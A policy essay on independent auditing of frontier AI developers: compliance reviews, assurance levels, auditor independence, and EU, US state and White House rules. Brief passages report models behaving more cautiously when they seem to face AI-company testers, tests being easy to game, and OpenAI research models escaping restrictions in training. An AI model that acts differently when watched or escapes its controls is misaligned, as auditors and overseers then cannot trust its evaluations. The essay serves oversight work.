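The largest gap is in checking compliance. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside tests and security certificates showed whether developers were following their safety frameworks. For example, a team might skip a test that the framework requires before staff may use a new model. SecureBio and UK AISI would later receive the finished model and might find nothing wrong with it. The SOC 2 auditor would be looking at passwords and access records. The company's safety committee might notice the missing result, but if it did not, the only remaining check would be an employee who knew about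 the rule and was willing to report the breach to the company.

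## Are there auditors who could do the work and stay independent?

Some organisations could do a compliance review today, and a few can already do the lightest kind of audit. Nobody has shown that they can audit a frontier developer thoroughly enough to catch deliberate deception. The people with the right skills also tend to depend on the developers for money or access. Other industries have rules that reduce much of the financial dependence, but the dependence on access is harder to fix.

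### The "fabricated option"

Developers have often defended soft wording in these promises by arguing that nobody could do the work. OpenAI hinted at this in 2023, when it made its example audits depend on finding qualified auditors, and in 2026 Anthropic gave it as a reason for limiting outside review. People argued both sides in a 2024 online discussion, after someone suggested that a more ambitious policy from Anthropic would have included strong third-party auditing.

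An Anthropic employee replied that they knew of no third party able to perform such an audit, and that METR had said it did not fill that role. The employee called third-party audit a "fabricated option", one that sounds available but does not exist. Anthropic had promised to ask outside experts for feedback and was funding new evaluators.

A critic answered that this misrepresented METR's position. METR had written that it was excited to try auditing, but that it had done its earlier work under a non-disclosure agreement and without the access it needed for a proper evaluation. The critic said Anthropic could share models with METR before release, give it better access and let it publish its findings. The critic did not know whether this would turn out well but thought Anthropic could try much harder, and added that an audit could cover security or procedures instead of a model's abilities.

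Someone from METR then joined in and mostly agreed with the critic. METR was short of staff and could not promise thorough evaluations for every leading company at short notice. But it thought that companies' willingness to grant access and share information limited the work more than its own capacity did. This was especially true of work that took little of its time, such as going through a checklist of good practice or placing a METR employee inside a company to observe.

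Events since then have largely supported the critic on access. Without first having to become a different kind of organisation, METR (2026) saw the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and published its doubts about the evidence. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies, much as METR had suggested two years earlier.

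The employee was closer to the truth about full audits, which Brundage and colleagues thought still did not exist at the end of 2025. Better access also does not guarantee a clear answer, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. METR had several kinds of access to GPT-5.6 Sol and still could not reliably measure what the model could do.

The employee's argument was weakest on procedures. Anthropic's October 2024 policy promised a third-party compliance review about once a year, so the company presumably expected to find someone who could do it. The argument is also partly circular, because accounting firms have little reason to train staff for audits that no company has committed to buying. The shortage may well last as long as the promises stay optional.

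The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, took a softer version of the employee's position in August 2025. It wrote that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments. It said outsiders could confirm that a company did its tests properly, check its claims by different methods, or supply expertise and staff the company lacks. In the Forum's view, this work complements a company's internal safety processes but does not replace them, because internal teams know their own systems best.

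That is reasonable, and it is also true in finance, where a company with outside auditors still needs its own accountants. But it doesn't follow that a developer should decide when outsiders come in and how deeply they look, which is how the Forum describes current practice. The third use is also barely outside review, since a biologist who designs a test because the company has no biologist is doing the company's own work.

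### How a compliance review could work

Homewood and colleagues wrote their guidance on compliance reviews because no such guidance seemed to exist. They set out options for six practical questions and combine those options into three packages.

They compare six kinds of firm that could do the reviews, looking at their knowledge of AI, risk management and compliance work, their reputation, and their ability to keep secrets. No kind of firm does well on everything. The "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) do well on everything except knowledge of AI. Law firms are good at interviewing staff, and in many countries legal privilege can protect their findings from disclosure. That might persuade a nervous company to allow a review, but it could also help the company keep the results quiet. The obvious solution is a team, typically led by an accounting firm with AI specialists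 as subcontractors.

The second question is what information the reviewers can use. Homewood and colleagues divide it into four tiers:

- Structural information shows how a company means to govern itself, for example in organisation charts and board minutes.
- Procedural information, such as internal reports and approval emails, shows how it puts those intentions into practice.
- Operational information shows what staff really do. Reviewers get it from interviews, from sitting in on meetings and from following a task from start to finish.
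- Technical information comes from the models and the systems around them, including logs and test results.

Third, the reviewers need a way to measure compliance. They could grade each sentence of the framework as it stands, which takes little work but leaves a lot to interpretation. They could instead turn each promise into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. Or they could grade how mature each of the company's processes is on a five-point scale, but Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes further than a compliance review needs to.

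The remaining questions are what the company discloses, whether a bad finding delays anything, and when reviews take place. The nuclear industry's international peer reviews are confidential, although a power plant may announce that it has had one. Scheduling reviews for fixed dates reassures outsiders, but staff may follow the rules more carefully just before the reviewers arrive. If a review is tied to a major release, that extra care comes when it matters most. Companies are likely to resist this, though, because the review could delay the release.

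| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in each relevant field |
| What information do they use? | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| How do they measure compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
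| What does the company disclose? | That a review took place | The overall result to the public, and a summary to key stakeholders | A summary to the public, and detailed results to key stakeholders |
| What does a bad finding delay? | Nothing | Certain actions, until a few key areas comply | Certain actions, until a wider set of key areas complies |
| When does it happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

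Take an imaginary developer, Larkspur, that chooses the more ambitious version. Its framework says it will test every new frontier model for help with biological weapons before staff use the model in their daily work. Larkspur hires an accounting firm, which brings in an evaluation firm. Together with Larkspur they turn the promise into an objective: the safety committee must see a full set of biology results before staff get access. They then agree on four controls:

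1. A named employee is responsible for the biology tests.
2. The results form lists every required test, including any that staff skipped.
3. The committee's chair signs and dates each decision.
4. The access system keeps staff out of a model until the chair has signed.

Larkspur introduced five models in the past year, and the reviewers pick three at random. The paperwork for two of them is in order. For the third, the chair signed on 9 June, but an IT ticket shows that 40 engineers got access on 2 June. In an interview, one of the engineers explains that a manager had switched off the block to prepare a demonstration. The evaluation firm also notices that staff ran one of the biology tests on an earlier version of the model, a mistake the accountants had missed.

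Before the review, Larkspur had named access to new models as a key area and said it would delay further internal launches if it did not comply there. It therefore can't give staff its next model until it removes the managers' power to switch off the block. The public learns only that Larkspur did not fully comply, while large customers and the government receive a summary.

Minimalist reviewers would have read the organisation chart, found that a safety committee existed, and probably missed the problem. Comprehensive reviewers could also have searched the system logs for people who used a model without a ticket, and tried to get past the block themselves. None of the three versions would show whether the biology tests were any good, because that concerns the framework's adequacy.

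This example doesn't depend on a new science of AI. In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues thought that leading developers could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious version as their first review. So if Anthropic has not held its annual compliance reviews, a lack of possible reviewers doesn't explain it very well.

### Four levels of audit

In a full audit, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims about safety and security, and to compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and the best practices in the industry. In January 2026 they proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At each higher level, the auditor relies less on the company's word.

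| Level | Typical length | Evidence and access | What a reader can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; its reasoning; a few internal documents; written statements by the company | The auditor found no glaring problems in the system examined | Practice may differ from the documents, and some abilities may need more skill to draw out |
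| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months or more | Partial access to the inside of key systems; samples of logs; records of decisions and computing power; interviews across departments | The company did what it claimed in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, or sustained concealment |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything and question any relevant employee | The conclusion is very likely true, and large hidden training runs are unlikely | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
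| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's hardware; several separate audit teams; unannounced inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Suppose a company claims that its staff are not using any model more dangerous than the ones it has described. At AAL-1, the auditor gets this in writing and accepts it. At AAL-2, the auditor compares the statement with records of how the company divided its computing power, and asks people in several departments which models they use. This would probably turn up an experimental model that managers had forgotten about, but not one they were determined to hide. At AAL-3, auditors track computing power continuously, so they should notice any large unexplained use. At AAL-4, auditors check the hardware itself instead of relying on the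 company's records, and even destroy sample components to look for signs of tampering.

AAL-4 draws on arms control verification, where each side assumes the other might cheat. Brundage and colleagues think it may eventually be necessary for an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. For now, they recommend that every frontier developer undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the few most advanced soon move up to AAL-2.

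They also want an audit report to list the assumptions behind its findings, for example that the company has not changed a particular filter, and the findings to lapse when an assumption stops being true. This would help a reader much more than a certificate that stays valid for three years even if the models change.

When they wrote, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They thought AAL-2 could follow by the middle of 2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, but only with significant investment. Some of METR's work has since gone beyond AAL-1. For its November review of automated research at Anthropic, METR had roughly the access AAL-2 calls for. But it looked at only one kind of risk, and there is no sign that it reran a sample of Anthropic's own tests, as an AAL-2 auditor should. Progress seems a little slower than Brundage and colleagues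 hoped.

### Secrets, cost and delay

Outsiders with deep access can leak a company's secrets or have them stolen. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, about a dozen a year. That suggests such incidents are fairly uncommon, but the theft of a frontier model's weights could do far more harm than most of them.

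Other industries have ways to reduce the risk. Reviewers can read sensitive papers in a supervised room, the company can log every file they open, and each reviewer can have access to only part of the material. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which a "clean team" studies a rival's confidential records but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would give an unfair advantage. A similar rule would matter for an evaluator that works inside several AI companies at once.

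Secure test environments can also protect the auditor, because a company that can watch an auditor's tests can train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software that hides each side's secrets from the other by running the test in a sealed part of a chip, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Existing methods are therefore good enough for documents and interviews, but much less proven for the deep access to models that AAL-3 would need.

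Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. A company that trains frontier models can afford this. A start-up might struggle, since some costs, such as lawyers' time, stay much the same however small the review is. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one employee to deal with the reviewers, and holding an internal review first to fix simple problems cheaply.

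Delay is a more serious problem, because an AAL-2 audit of one release might finish just as the next model came out. Brundage and colleagues propose checking what changes quickly more often than what changes slowly. Auditors could examine a company's committees and safety culture once or twice a year, review a new model or a serious incident when it occurs, and use software to watch for daily changes to filters and settings. Only the reviews of new models and incidents could hold up a launch, and they would be shorter because the auditors would already know the company.

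### Standards that do not exist yet

Auditors also need technical standards and reliable tests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that, without standards, assessors design their studies differently, which makes the results hard to compare. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it, and that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game.

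Auditing is also harder because models can respond differently depending on who seems to be testing them. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the research organisation Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who they seemed to be talking to. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer with people who appeared to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder for testers to notice. The effect is a difficulty for embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company.

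Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors should sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is less convinced, because records of past use cannot reveal a problem before it happens. They may both be right, in which case an auditor needs tests to look for new dangers, and records of real use to check those tests.

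*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that experts on AI risk disagree about so many basic facts that the field does not yet have a settled science. It concludes that companies should have to prove their research is safe before they continue it, instead of outsiders having to show that a model is dangerous. This is a strong argument against treating a good test result as proof of safety, but auditors would still be needed, because someone independent would have to judge the company's proof.

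The immaturity of the science also affects some kinds of review much more than others. It hinders attempts to certify that a model is safe, but it barely hinders an auditor who is checking whether a committee signed a form on 2 June or 9 June.

Developers are writing some of the first standards themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle is that companies should have time to fix a problem before assessors publish it. Security researchers often accept the same condition, since publishing an unfixed weakness can help attackers. But the time allowed needs a limit, or a company could delay an embarrassing report by fixing the problem slowly.

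In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the talks followed a proposal by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. A shared body would make results easier to compare and stop each company from picking its own tester. However, FINRA answers to a government regulator, and a body that answered only to its members might set standards they could all easily meet.

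A badly chosen standard can make an audit almost useless, even if the law requires the audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope appears too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes a related complaint from businesses that buy AI, which want independent assurance they can point to but have no reliable way to find it or judge its quality. Fathom promotes independent verification of AI, so it has reason to emphasise this demand, but the complaint is plausible. A hospital choosing between two chatbots can't easily tell careful testing from superficial testing. It also has to consider how old the test results are, because a system that passed last month may behave differently after an update.

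### Too few people

Chiodo believes an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. He told Krywko that auditors cannot audit a role that none of them understands. He also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them will get as little done as one with no documents.

If Chiodo is right about matching roles, no existing evaluator is close to able to audit a whole frontier developer. METR's team at Anthropic has six members. Auditors also have to recruit from the same small group of experts as developers do, and developers can offer those experts more computing power and a chance to build the models.

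But the standard seems too strict for most kinds of review. In the Larkspur example, the reviewers caught a broken rule even though none of them could have trained the model. Even for a full audit, several organisations can divide the work, with one taking responsibility for the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for AAL-2 and above, along with a scheme to accredit auditors in particular specialities. They also hope that automation will take over some routine checks.

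Big accounting and consulting firms could supply enough staff, as Anthropic's partnership with Accenture suggests. In 2025, Homewood and colleagues were unsure whether the Big Four would find such a small market attractive or want to risk their reputations on it. They also rated consulting firms low on both AI expertise and compliance reviews, so these firms' staff would still need to work with specialists.

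### Who pays, and who opens the door

Companies usually pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep them happy. This pressure is stronger when an auditor has few possible clients, and a specialist in frontier AI might have only five or six. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. Selling other services to the same company adds to the pressure. But Homewood and colleagues point out that companies usually want an auditor with a good reputation, so auditors also have a financial reason to protect theirs.

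Rules can strengthen that second incentive. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, draw their income from a range of sources, and observe a waiting period before their staff move to or from an AI company. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. Anthropic already bars reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company.

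None of this solves the problem of access. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told CalMatters that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026)). She wondered what they were leaving unsaid. METR has acknowledged such omissions from its Frontier Risk Report.

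Embedding evaluators gives them more access but may make them less independent. Chiodo warned that auditors with a badge and a desk would soon be going to Friday staff drinks and find it hard to criticise people who had become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, a retired law professor who directs a consultancy, told Krywko the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both were also suspicious of Anthropic's right to redact confidential material, even though Amodei had ruled out removing a finding just because it was unfavourable.

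These warnings come from people with a stake in the outcome. Chiodo audits AI companies, and his view that audit teams should mirror development teams would make each audit much bigger. Brundage's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research, the product-testing company UL Solutions and an insurer of AI risks, all of which could gain from a larger market for audits. These interests justify a little more scepticism about their calls for many more auditors. They don't make the arguments wrong, though, and the danger of auditors growing too friendly with the companies they audit is well known in banking and accounting.

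METR's November review is some evidence against the fear of capture. METR's team had close contact with Anthropic's staff and still published a conclusion that was uncomfortable for the company. One review isn't conclusive, though, especially one done near the start of the relationship, before friendships had much time to form. Rotating reviewers regularly would help, but they would leave just as they had learned how the company works.

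An auditor's ties to a social movement can matter as well as its ties to the companies. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Such ties could lead an evaluator to exaggerate a danger, or to be too lenient with a company whose staff come from the same circles. Outsiders can best judge this by examining the evidence an evaluator publishes, which is harder when the company has redacted most of it.

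Government assessors depend on politicians instead. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the new name for CAISI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. An informal channel would make it easier for the White House to help a favoured company or punish a hostile one. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found similar doubts about the independence of private evaluators, just as Anthropic and OpenAI were giving them more work.

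No single assessor is free of pressure, so it makes sense to use several that face different pressures. A private auditor has less reason than a government institute to please the White House, but more reason to please OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues propose that private organisations do most of the auditing while a public-backed body accredits them and can remove those that do it badly, as happens with the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The White House accord does not provide such a system, because it leaves open who qualifies as an auditor.

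Such a body could also weaken the companies' control over access. Standard terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. If a developer withheld a document without a good reason, the auditor could draw the worst reasonable conclusion and publish it, as financial auditors can already do by qualifying their opinion or declining to give one. Evaluators who work by invitation can seldom risk doing that, because the company may not invite them again.

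## Do laws and the White House accord now require outside audits?

No American or European law in force requires a frontier developer to have an outside auditor check whether it follows its safety framework. Illinois will be the first place to require this, from January 2028. The European Union's code of practice comes closest today, because companies that sign it agree to let outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with two exceptions. California and New York only require developers to disclose how they use outsiders. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies promised to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. They have since agreed to hire one by 31 December, but nobody is responsible for penalising a company that doesn't.

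### Europe's code and its two exceptions

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. The Act lets them do all of this with their own staff. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one accepted way to meet the Act's duties and is stricter about involving outsiders.

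Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a company must have independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and good information security. The company must give them adequate access, information and time. It must also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. If no outsider evaluated the model, the company must justify this in the report.

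One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed in full. Roughly, the newer model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and the company must not know of any difference that would make it riskier. The exception is reasonable for a small, cheap version of an existing chatbot but harder to apply to a flagship model, since a company rarely launches one that is no more capable than the last.

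The other exception applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI attached a similar condition to the example audits in its 2023 framework, but the code makes the exception harder to invoke. A company has to start looking early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If it still finds nobody, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risk is acceptable. A company that hadn't seriously looked would have trouble justifying its use of the exception to the AI Office.

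The code's main duty concerns test results. It doesn't require a company to have an outsider check whether staff followed the safety framework. It relies on the company's own assessments and internal assurance for that, with outside assurance only where appropriate.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It must still meet the Act's duties, but can try to show that it does so in some other way. OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that it "may" seek outside input, but by signing the code it committed to outside evaluation unless one of the exceptions applies.

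Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code is not a law, so any fine would be for breaking the Act. But a signatory that skipped the outside evaluation without a valid reason would lose its simplest way to show that it had complied with the Act.

### A duty to say whether outsiders are involved

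California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must publish a safety framework describing how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing the model.

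A developer could comply by stating that it used no third parties. The "if at all" clause in the 2024 Seoul commitments has a similar effect, but California can punish a company that omits this information or lies. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

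Disclosure still lets customers and journalists compare companies and ask why one of them had no outside testers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California's law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, but gives public bodies some power to verify their claims. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which suggests that verification is the less developed part of the approach.

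SB 53 may affect outside review more through another provision, which requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under the law. If a developer wrote "our safeguards will be audited by an independent firm every year" in its framework, failing to hold the audit could be illegal. A developer that wrote "we may consult experts where appropriate" would not run that risk. The law therefore makes firm promises more valuable to the public but legally riskier for the companies that make them.

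This may help explain why OpenAI used weaker verbs in its framework for regulators than in its voluntary one. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework for California and describes the RSP as its voluntary policy. Its promise of an annual compliance review is in the RSP, so California probably could not enforce that promise unless Anthropic repeated it in the compliance framework.

Legislators rewrote much of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in early 2026 to match California's law. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found that the laws of California, New York and Illinois are very similar in scope and substance, with the "prominent exception" of Illinois's audit provisions.

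### The audit clauses that legislators dropped

California and New York both considered mandatory audits before settling for disclosure. California came closest in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026 to check their compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people would use them.

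A July 2025 version of SB 53 would also have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to assess whether they had followed their safety protocols. The delay would have given auditors more than four years to develop standards and recruit staff. Legislators removed the audit requirement in early September 2025, shortly before the bill's final passage, and kept the disclosure rules.

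New York dropped its audit requirement at an earlier stage. As introduced in March 2025, the RAISE Act would have required large developers to have a third party audit their compliance every year. The sponsors removed this requirement before both houses passed the bill in June, so it was already gone when Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to bring the law closer to California's.

The dropped clauses all required compliance reviews, which accounting firms could carry out more easily than other kinds of outside review. A shortage of experts able to judge whether a model is dangerous was therefore a fairly weak reason to drop them. The lack of agreed audit criteria was a better reason. Delaying the requirement until 2030, as in SB 53, was a sensible way to address that problem, though it would have left companies unaudited during several years of rapid progress.

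### Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act goes "a significant step further" than California's and New York's laws because it requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year.

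The duty applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the duty to have a safety framework also starts on the later date. This timing is logical, since an auditor needs a framework to check. But if auditors wait for a year of records, their first reports might not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

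The Illinois law covers several details that companies' own promises usually leave open. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. Anthropic's promise of an annual compliance review specifies neither access nor publication. The Illinois audit requirement also has a trigger that doesn't depend on the company's judgement, so a company can't avoid the audit by deciding that its latest model poses no new danger.

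A bad audit result could also have legal consequences, because Illinois requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks. If an auditor found that a developer had skipped a test its framework required, that could be a violation. The state attorney general, the only official who can enforce the law, could then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law doesn't appear to require a company to delay a release while it fixes the problems an auditor found.

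These penalties are small for the companies. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, so the penalty for ignoring the duty once might be no larger than the cost of the audit. Most companies would still comply, because a state lawsuit over AI safety would hurt their reputation and frighten business customers. But the penalty gives them little financial reason to pay for more than the cheapest audit the law allows.

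What an auditor can check also depends on how specific the company's promises are. If a developer commits to testing a model by a set time, the auditor can check its records, but if it promises only to test models "where appropriate", the auditor may have to accept almost any date. Illinois requires frameworks to cover certain subjects, including third-party evaluations, but developers can do so in loose language. The law could therefore lead to careful audits of undemanding frameworks.

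The revenue threshold leaves another gap, because a start-up with little income would be exempt from the audit even if its model were as dangerous as those of the biggest companies. The exemption spares small firms a heavy cost, but investors can give a company billions of dollars for computing power long before it has $500 million in sales.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as part of a broader move from transparency to verification. That may prove right, but so far only Illinois has made that move for frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law otherwise follows the same template as California's and New York's, so those states could copy the audit clause fairly easily later.

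### Rules for the auditors themselves

Two other state efforts in 2026 concerned who may call themselves an AI auditor, but neither obliges developers to hire one. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, describes them as groundwork for "independent verification organisations" that would check developers' safety procedures and legal compliance.

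California enacted two bills. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for these organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. An evaluator such as METR, which is based in California, might have to register before continuing some of its work, depending on what the law counts as an audit. Registration could help buyers avoid unqualified firms, but the paperwork could discourage small research groups.

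Virginia is at an earlier stage. Under HB 797, a legislative commission on technology and science must study how the state could license independent auditors and must recommend a bill. Legislators may consider one in early 2027.

If this work goes well, auditors will have standards and a licence by the time Illinois developers need audits in 2028. Illinois will require the audits while California decides what makes an auditor competent, though it would have been simpler for one state to do both. The Transparency Coalition advised legislators on both states' bills, so it has reason to present them as parts of a single plan. The states have not formally linked the bills, and an auditor registered in California would not automatically qualify in Illinois.

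| Instrument | Who has the duty | Role for outsiders | Start date | Main exceptions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed | Independent evaluation of models with systemic risk | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | A similarly safe model; no qualified evaluator found | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaking the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | None required; the company discloses how it uses them | January 2026 | Redactions for secrets and safety | $1 million per violation |
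| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers | None required; similar disclosure | January 2027 | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Annual independent audit of compliance | January 2028 for audits | Developers with lower revenue | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Independent assessment of whether controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | None stated | None |

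### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The company signatories were the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Amazon and Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign. Both had signed the White House commitments of 2023, and neither appears to have given a public reason for not signing the accord.

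The idea reportedly came from Zuckerberg. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, cites a source who said that he began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. The text is about a page long, without the signatures. According to the account of it in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company commits to "four layers of controls and audits":

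1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
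4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord's promise of outside review is firmer than those in most of the companies' own frameworks, because its clause on auditors has no "may", "where appropriate" or "if we deem". The accord also covers training, which outside testers of a finished product never see. OpenAI's research models escaped their restrictions at that stage in July and September. If the auditor identifies a problem, the board committee must make sure the company fixes it. Anthropic and OpenAI don't specify what happens after a bad finding in their own promises of outside review.

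For Meta, xAI and Nvidia in particular, the accord is a large step on paper because their own frameworks promised so little. Anthropic and OpenAI may need to change less because they had already announced that outside evaluators would work inside their offices.

The required audit is fairly narrow. Controls can operate as intended and still be inadequate. If a company intends its monitoring system to review 5% of its agents' actions, an auditor might confirm that it does and sign a clean report, even though a dangerous action is far more likely to fall among the other 95%. The accord doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 5% is enough, whether the company's capability thresholds are in the right place, or whether staff followed the safety framework. An auditor could examine all of this, but only if the company agreed to the scope.

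The text also doesn't specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. One might hire several specialist teams and give them access to its training systems, while another might pay the firm that designed its controls to confirm, after a short review, that they work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from strict rules on qualifications, but the problem of firms checking their own designs is familiar from accounting.

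Desai mentions a new product that might fit the accord's wording well. The main association of American accountants and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, have combined a SOC 2 examination with technical tests that assessors repeat every quarter. Retesting would be useful, but the product is designed to reassure businesses that buy AI agents, so it is unlikely to cover in depth whether a developer could lose control of a model in training.

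The companies didn't promise to publish the auditor's findings. The reports go to the board committee, and the public may learn only that an assessment took place. The text also set no date or frequency for audits, so a company that had done nothing by the end of November could still say it was preparing to comply.

### "Morally binding"

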